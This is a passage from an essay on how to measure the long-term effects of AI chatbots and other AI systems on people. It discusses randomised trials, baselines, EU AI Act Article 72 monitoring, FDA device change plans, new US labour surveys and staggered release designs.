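Nobody has published an estimate of how those few days affected users. OpenAI might have been able to make one if it had assigned the A/B groups at random and asked people in both about their mood, decisions or quarrels. Because serious harm is rare, a small group using the model briefly might have shown no effect, but the comparison would at least have measured how users were doing.

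### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial of 981 people by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked, which made nine groups. They measured participants' loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

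The voice versions of the chatbot at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among people who used it heavily. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce dependence. In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less.

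Random assignment supports causal comparisons between kinds of chatbot and kinds of conversation, but not causal claims about heavy use, because participants chose how long to chat. Lonely people may chat more, or long chats may make people lonely. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites the trial among its evidence that chatbots can contribute to long-term withdrawal and loneliness. The trial supports that claim only weakly, because it lasted four weeks and had no group without a chatbot, so it could not estimate the effect of using one compared with not using one.

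The participants could also have been using ChatGPT for a couple of years before the trial. Suppose earlier use had already raised a woman's score on a loneliness scale from 40 to 46, and four weeks of the trial raised it to 47. The researchers would record a baseline of 46 and a rise of one point. That baseline is right for measuring the effect of four more weeks, but it is too late to capture the six-point rise from her earlier chatbot use.

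The random assignment keeps earlier use from biasing the comparison between the groups, but earlier use can still change the effect. Someone with settled habits may respond less to a new voice than someone who has never used a chatbot. Researchers could recruit only people without experience, but by 2025 those people were probably unusual in other ways.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines an AI system's usefulness as a person's ability after using it minus their ability before. "Before" can mean either the person's ability before any exposure to AI or their current unaided ability. Suppose a translator used to finish ten pages a day. After two years with an AI tool, she finishes fourteen with it and eight without it.

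- Change in what she can do unaided: 8 − 10 = −2 pages
- Help from the tool today: 14 − 8 = +6 pages
- Total change in her output: 14 − 10 = +4 pages

A researcher who first meets her after two years can measure only the six pages. Without the earlier figure of ten, he can't tell that part of the tool's apparent benefit makes up for a skill she has lost.

### Chatbots in classrooms

Schools faced the same problem with far less control over the product. In *A Framework for institutional change in the age of AI*, Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein (2026) use Reich and Dukes's distinction between an "adoption technology", which schools introduce after somebody has tested it, and an "arrival technology", which comes into use before schools understand it. Calculators also came from outside education, but new kinds appeared roughly ten years apart, so teachers had time to adjust. Teachers had no such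 interval with ChatGPT, and a study of one version may be out of date before the term ends.

Schools and universities had some baseline data, such as the grades going back to 2016 at the large Midwestern university discussed earlier. But after 2022 a student could get a good grade for a chatbot's work, so grades from before and after that year might not measure the same thing. Few institutions are likely to have kept regular records of how well students could write or solve problems unaided, because until then much of their homework showed it.

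Researchers can still run experiments in classrooms where some students already use AI. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) describes one with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Compared with students who had no tutor, those with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor got 48% better grades in practice sessions but did 17% worse in the exam, after the tutor was removed. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided this loss.

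That experiment provides good evidence about the tutor because access to it was randomly assigned. If students in the comparison group had used ChatGPT at home, the two groups would have been more alike and the measured effects probably smaller. The experiment can't show how the students would have done if chatbots had never appeared. Riva and colleagues find that most of the evidence on AI and human abilities covers periods of minutes to weeks, so even a well-designed experiment usually provides little evidence about effects over several years of schooling.

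### Linking a long-run outcome to one model

In longer studies, it is difficult to identify which model caused an effect. Denton and colleagues point out that many other things influence people's lives while they use AI, and that panel studies and repeated diaries are hard to run on a large scale. Any results usually come too late for developers to use in training the model studied.

The model also changes during the study. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch in May 2024. If a researcher had surveyed the same users at the start and end of that year and found that they were lonelier, she could not have said which version was responsible, or whether any was. Many of them would also have used other companies' chatbots.

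A developer could make this easier by keeping randomly chosen groups of users on different versions for several months. Comparing the groups would show how the versions' effects differ. But people can switch to another chatbot, and a company that considers the new version safer would have good reason not to withhold it. The experiment also could not measure effects that both versions share.

Denton and colleagues want developers to turn long-run evidence into measures they can use while training a model. This seems more practical than waiting for long-run results on each version. If several studies found that a certain kind of flattery harms people over a year, a developer could test for that flattery in an afternoon. The test is useful only as long as the behaviour still predicts the harm for new models and new users.

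### What data from after a release can support

A company doesn't need to know what caused a problem before acting on it. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update without estimating its effect on anyone's health. The old version was available, so withdrawing the update unnecessarily would have done little harm, while waiting for better evidence could have exposed hundreds of millions of people to the fault. Similarly, if more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal plans, it should respond well whether or not it contributed to their distress.

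Data collected after a release can also support comparisons between versions, even when the outcome concerns users. Suppose OpenAI randomly chose which users received a safety update first, and that half of those who show signs of suicidal planning in one week normally show them again in the next. By the formula used earlier for the help desk, detecting a drop from 50% to 45% would take about 1,560 such people in each group. At a rate of 0.15%, each group would need about a million users, a small share of ChatGPT's audience.

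Interpreting the result would be harder than collecting the data. If the update made the chatbot more formal, people might stop confiding in it, and the number of flagged conversations would fall even though nobody felt better. The company would need another measure, such as a voluntary survey or an agreement to link answers to health records. It would also have to decide whether it was acceptable to delay the update for half of the users, and might limit the delay to a few days.

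Repeated measurements that start after release can estimate later change, but not the part of the effect that came before the first measurement. If OpenAI repeated its October 2025 estimates with the same detector, it could see whether distress had become more common among people who were already using ChatGPT at that time. It would still need a comparison group to attribute that change to ChatGPT.

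New features give companies another chance to take a baseline, because existing users have not yet been exposed to them. In August 2026 OpenAI began introducing ChatGPT for Teens, a version with parental controls and limits on sensitive conversations. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports the first figures. Fewer than 2% of teenagers used the chatbot for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

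Some of those teenagers would have stopped anyway. If 40% of equally long conversations end within any given five minutes, the reminder accounts for at most about ten percentage points. OpenAI could measure the reminder's effect by leaving it out of a small random share of conversations. It also reported that users with access to the teen version sent more messages about education. If it compared them with their own behaviour before August, the start of the school year could explain the increase. Comparing them with teenagers still waiting for the new version would avoid that problem.

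Outside testers can check whether such a feature works, but they seldom see enough users to measure its effects. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, set up more than a dozen accounts and held conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. According to The Korea Times, alerts to parents often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that much of the testing may have finished before then. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. A new test that records when each link became active could settle this. Finding out whether the alerts protect teenagers would require comparing families with and without them, preferably starting before the alerts reach everyone.

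## What rules and proposals ask to be measured before release

Monitoring rules for AI mostly concern how well a system performs, but a system can perform well without helping the people it affects. For example, if a hospital buys software that warns nurses when a patient is likely to deteriorate, the supplier can check whether the warnings are as accurate in June as they were in January. Finding out whether the software saves lives also requires the death rate from before the hospital started using it, and preferably the rate on similar wards without it.

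### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or forms part of a medical device. The current text of the law, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. They use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements on risks such as bias, inaccuracy and vulnerability to attack. Each provider must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation.

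Article 72 does not mention a baseline of outcomes. Suppose hiring software matches experienced recruiters' judgments on 80% of applications, both at launch and a year later. Its performance is steady, but the share of older applicants who get an interview may have fallen from 20% to 15% since the employer began using it. The employer's records from before then could show the fall, but Article 72 does not oblige the provider to ask for them.

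The Act originally empowered the Commission to adopt a harmonised template for plans, which could have included such a baseline. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed that power to give providers more flexibility. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template. The template could still include a field for outcomes before deployment, but providers could leave it blank. Differences between plans will also make providers' results harder to compare.

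The Omnibus changed several dates too:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general start date, which still covers Article 72 |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance and template |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements begin for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements begin for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
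| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a policy tracker, likewise gives August 2026 as the start of monitoring for AI in regulated products. But the duty probably has little effect yet, because the requirements that providers are supposed to check compliance with, and most of the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, start to apply only in December 2027 or August 2028.

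The guidance may also arrive too late for a good baseline. A provider that plans a release in December 2027 and wants a full year of earlier data, to allow for seasonal changes, would have to start collecting in December 2026, nine months before the guidance is due.

Systems already on the market when the requirements begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the provider sold the first unit of a model, so the provider can keep selling unchanged copies. If a private hospital starts using such a system in 2026 and the provider redesigns it in 2030, the provider's duties may begin four years after the first patients were exposed. Any outcome the provider first measures then has a baseline taken after four years of use.

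The best opportunity for an earlier measurement may be the Act's provisions on real-world testing, which the Omnibus extends to AI in more kinds of regulated product. A provider that tests a system in a few hospitals could easily record patients' outcomes there beforehand, and in other hospitals at the same time. The Omnibus does not require this, and for one group of products, including machinery, it describes the aim of such tests as verifying that a system meets the technical requirements.

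### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many AI health tools as medical devices. Developers often want to update these tools, so the FDA lets them submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the developer will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the developer can make those changes without submitting a new application for each one.

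Such a plan includes a baseline, because the developer tests each new version against standards it set in advance. But the baseline normally describes the device rather than its effect on patients. For example, if a plan lets a developer retrain stroke-detection software as long as it still finds 90% of strokes, the developer can comply without knowing whether patients now get treatment sooner.

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in everyday use, including how to detect when performance declines. Everyday use is a more realistic test than a fixed set of scans. However, the request focused on performance, and a request for comment does not oblige developers to measure anything.

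Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The share of tools actually monitored could be higher or lower, because some developers may monitor their tools without a plan and others may not follow the plan they have.

Dolin and colleagues say that monitoring, where it happens, is mostly manual and sporadic, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices a problem. They want hospitals to compare a sample of cases from before deployment with later samples, using tests with a known risk of false alarms and missed changes. The tests would check accuracy and look for changes in the data, such as a disease becoming more common in winter or new medical guidelines changing which patients count as ill.

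They also warn that an average can hide a decline in one group of patients. Suppose software finds 90% of cases in every group at first, but later finds only 70% in one group that makes up a tenth of all cases. The overall rate falls to 88%. A hospital that tolerates a drop of three points would raise no alarm, although the software now misses three times as many cases in that group. Checking each group separately requires more confirmed diagnoses, which are often slow or expensive to obtain.

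The argument for proper tests is convincing, but even a perfect test of accuracy can mislead when a tool changes the outcome it predicts. Suppose a hospital first runs its warning software without showing nurses the warnings. Of every 100 patients the software flags, 40 deteriorate. Once nurses see the warnings, they prevent half of these cases, so only 20 deteriorate. Measured the same way, the warnings are now right half as often, even though the software has helped 20 of every 100 flagged patients.

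The same figures would appear if the software did nothing and the flagged patients were healthier than before. The hospital could tell which explanation is right by continuing to run the software on a few randomly chosen wards without showing staff the warnings. If 40 in 100 flagged patients still deteriorate on those wards, the warnings are working, but if only 20 do, the patients themselves have become healthier.

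### Linking usage to what happens to people

Some researchers want governments to collect much more than performance data. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, propose linking three sorts of information:

- how far AI models have spread, including the amount of use in each industry and region
- what people do with particular applications, such as screening CVs or seeking therapy
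- incidents and wider effects on society

The companies that run the models would report most of the figures on spread, and application developers would report most of those on use. Parts of such a system exist, such as the Census Bureau's survey of firms, but nobody has built all of it. Stein and colleagues do not call for measuring before each release.

Even so, Stein and colleagues' proposal could help supply baselines. Governments have employment and health statistics from long before chatbots, but usually don't know where people started using chatbots or how much. If call centres' use of chatbots rose sharply in one region and hardly at all in another, researchers could compare changes in call-centre employment in both, using years of earlier figures. But they would have to assume that employment in the two regions would otherwise have followed parallel trends, so Stein and colleagues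 are a little optimistic in suggesting that linked data would allow causal conclusions.

They prefer to combine voluntary and compulsory reporting. Voluntary reporting is more flexible, but companies with unflattering data may choose not to take part. British law already lets the national statistics office compel businesses to answer certain surveys. Neither approach works well for models that people download and run on their own computers, because no company sees how people use them.

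Stein and colleagues cite drug monitoring as a successful example from another industry. But new drugs usually go through randomised trials before sale, so monitoring adds to an existing estimate of their effects, whereas most chatbots were released to the public without such an estimate.

Tanjaya and Pratt make similar recommendations for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, they recommend that organisations publish usage data, support research on social effects such as changes in employment, report incidents and share user feedback. Some of this has begun, and they collected more than 70 examples. These practices all concern models already in use.

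A lack of common standards is one of the main obstacles they identify. If one company counts weekly users and another counts hours of conversation, nobody can add the figures together. A company that changes its definition can also create a break in its data, like the one in the Census Bureau's AI series.

### New questions in American surveys

In spring 2026, nine US senators from both parties asked federal agencies for better data on how AI affects workers. Congress had already told the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track jobs that AI creates or destroys. The Foundation for American Innovation then drafted questions for two existing surveys. The Bureau plans a third survey, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch*.

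| Survey | Who answers | What it would ask about AI | Start and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Longitudinal Survey of Youth | A new group of young people, for decades | Use at work and school, and employers' rules | First interviews in 2027; AI questions proposed in June 2026 |
| Current Population Survey | About 60,000 households a month | Use at work, how often, and whether the employer provides the tool | No start date; proposed in June 2026 |
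| American Time Use Survey | People who record a full day's activities | Which tasks people use AI for | Planned for two years from January 2027; awaiting clearance when FedScoop reported |

All these questions come too late to record how people worked before they first used a chatbot. But the Current Population Survey and the time-use survey have measured work and daily activities since long before ChatGPT, so researchers have earlier figures for whole occupations or age groups. They could compare changes in working hours between occupations where many people now use AI and those where few do.

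Developers often keep release dates secret, so an outside researcher can't plan a baseline for a particular product. A survey that asks the same questions every month will have a recent baseline whenever the product is released.

The Foundation for American Innovation also proposes an annual supplement that would ask workers how many extra hours they would need to do the same work without AI. Workers would have to estimate the counterfactual themselves, which the developers in METR's study did badly even for tasks they had just finished. The Foundation accepts that the resulting productivity figures could be noisy.

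Records that employers already file would avoid some of these problems. Nearly all American employers report their workers' pay to state unemployment insurance systems every quarter, but most states don't ask for the worker's occupation. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes adding it. Goldschlag proposes linking firms' survey answers about AI to records of their employees, and having AI companies share usage data with statistical agencies. Researchers could then see pay and hiring at each firm before it adopted AI, much as they did for individual workers using Danish tax records.

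The two proposals disagree about the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, which records hiring and departures. Goldschlag wants it to ask about AI too. The Foundation thinks the detailed questions on occupations and wages that the senators suggested would burden businesses and could reduce response rates. It also thinks the 7,000 to 8,000 firms that answer each month are too few to study individual occupations. Its argument is persuasive for occupations, but a short question about whether a firm uses AI would be much less of a burden.

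The American Institutes for Research (AIR), a research organisation, has announced *The AI Century Study*, which would follow American children who grow up with AI, along with their families, for 100 years. It would use surveys, interviews and, where appropriate, school, employment and health records. AIR says data collection has yet to begin.

These children will never have lived in a world without chatbots, so the study can't compare their lives before and after AI arrived. It could still record how a child reads or sleeps before first using a particular kind of AI. But AIR will not control which children use which kinds of AI, and parents who give a six-year-old a chatbot may differ from other parents in many ways. AIR describes the study as a way to document patterns and associations, which is a reasonable aim without an experiment.

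### Planning a release so that its effects can be measured

A developer can plan before release how to measure a product's effect, and a regulator could require it to do so. The simplest step is to survey a sample of likely users before any announcement of the product. The survey should cover outcomes that exist without the product, such as sleep, grades or time with friends, and participants should agree in advance to a follow-up.

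A survey alone gives only a before-after comparison. To also estimate what would have happened without the product, the developer can release it to different groups in random order. Randomizing the order avoids the problem with Facebook's unplanned spread, which reached selective colleges first.

Suppose a developer wants to offer a study assistant to 30 school districts. It draws lots to divide them into three groups of ten and gives them access in January, March and May. Pupils take a test without the assistant at the end of December, February and April. In this invented example, the groups happen to start level:

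| Group | December | February | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access from January | 50 | 53 | 56 |
| Access from March | 50 | 52 | 55 |
| Access from May | 50 | 52 | 54 |

In February, the January group is one point ahead of the districts still waiting. By April, the January group is two points ahead of the May group, and the March group is one point ahead of it. The assistant therefore raises scores by about one point after two months and two points after four.

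To measure the effect after a year, the developer has to delay the release in some districts for a year. This group can be small if the product has many users. Suppose a developer gives a new chatbot feature to 990,000 people and withholds it from 10,000 others, chosen at random. If the developer can measure everyone's mood, it has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect on mood of about 0.03 standard deviations.

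Measuring rare harms requires a much larger group. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning. If an outcome affects that share of people without the feature, the same design with a group of 10,000 would have a good chance of detecting an increase only if the rate rose by about 0.11 percentage points, to 0.26%. It would miss most plausible effects on an outcome that rare.

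A regulator could also require developers to keep each major version, with its settings and instructions, for several years after withdrawing it, so that evaluators can compare it with later ones. The Omnibus already lets the EU's AI Office, for the systems it supervises, demand access and order companies to keep data and documents needed to check compliance. It does not specifically mention keeping old models in working order. Some old versions have known faults, so developers could limit access to approved testers.

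### Objections to these designs

The most obvious objection is cost, since a small company may not be able to afford a survey before every update, and most updates don't need one. A regulator could limit the duty to major releases by companies with many users. Stein and colleagues mention a precedent in the EU's Digital Services Act, which has rules for platforms with more than 45 million active users in the EU. They also warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives, so independent researchers may need public money as well as access to data. They suggest protecting users' privacy by anonymising the data or asking users to donate it.

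Companies may also fear losing customers to a rival while some users wait. A lottery need not delay a release already planned in stages, because it changes only who gets access first. Holding a group back for a long time costs more, but if the group contains 1% of users, the company can still serve the other 99%. A rule that applied to every large developer would reduce the disadvantage further. Companies may also want to keep usage figures from competitors. They could give the data to a statistical agency, although Stein and colleagues note that full confidentiality has led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety in other industries.

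People in the held-back group may use a rival product anyway. Suppose 80% of people with access to a new chatbot use it, 30% of the held-back group use a similar one, and people with access score one point higher on a loneliness scale. Access increases chatbot use by only 50 percentage points, so using a chatbot raises loneliness by about two points (1 / 0.5). This calculation assumes that the two chatbots have the same effect and that access affects loneliness only through use. The result applies only to people who would use a chatbot only if given access.

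Withholding a useful product from people because they lost a lottery can seem unfair. This objection is strong when earlier evidence shows a large benefit, or when an update repairs a dangerous fault, and the company should then release the product or update to everyone at once. For most new products, nobody knows whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and those who wait are spared any early faults. If a company can serve only some customers at first, a lottery is arguably fairer than giving priority to those who pay most. The developer should decide in advance what result would end the delay early, either by giving everyone the product or by withdrawing it.

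Spillover between users is harder to deal with, because a product can also affect people who don't have it. Suppose 10% of job seekers in a city find work each month. A developer gives an AI application writer to half of them, and 12% of that half find work, compared with 8% of the others. The tool has moved jobs from one group to the other without raising the total number of people who find work, so the four-point gap makes it look more beneficial than it is. Spillover can also hide an effect, for instance when pupils with a study assistant share what they learn with classmates who don't have it.

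Randomly choosing whole cities or school districts solves much of this problem, because most of the spillover then stays within a group, but it also makes the estimate less precise. Suppose 40 districts have 500 pupils each, and 2% of the variation in scores lies between districts. The effective sample shrinks by a factor of 1 + (500 − 1) × 0.02, or about 11, so the 20,000 pupils give about as much information as 1,800 pupils assigned individually.

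Researchers can't take a baseline for an effect they don't expect. A broad survey before the release helps a little, and permission to consult health or school records helps more, because the records already contain many outcomes from before the release. The best protection is to hold the release back from a randomly chosen group, which researchers can compare with other users on outcomes they think of only later. If doctors notice six months after a release that heavy users are sleeping badly, researchers can immediately ask both groups about their sleep, even without a baseline, as long as the held-back group still exists.
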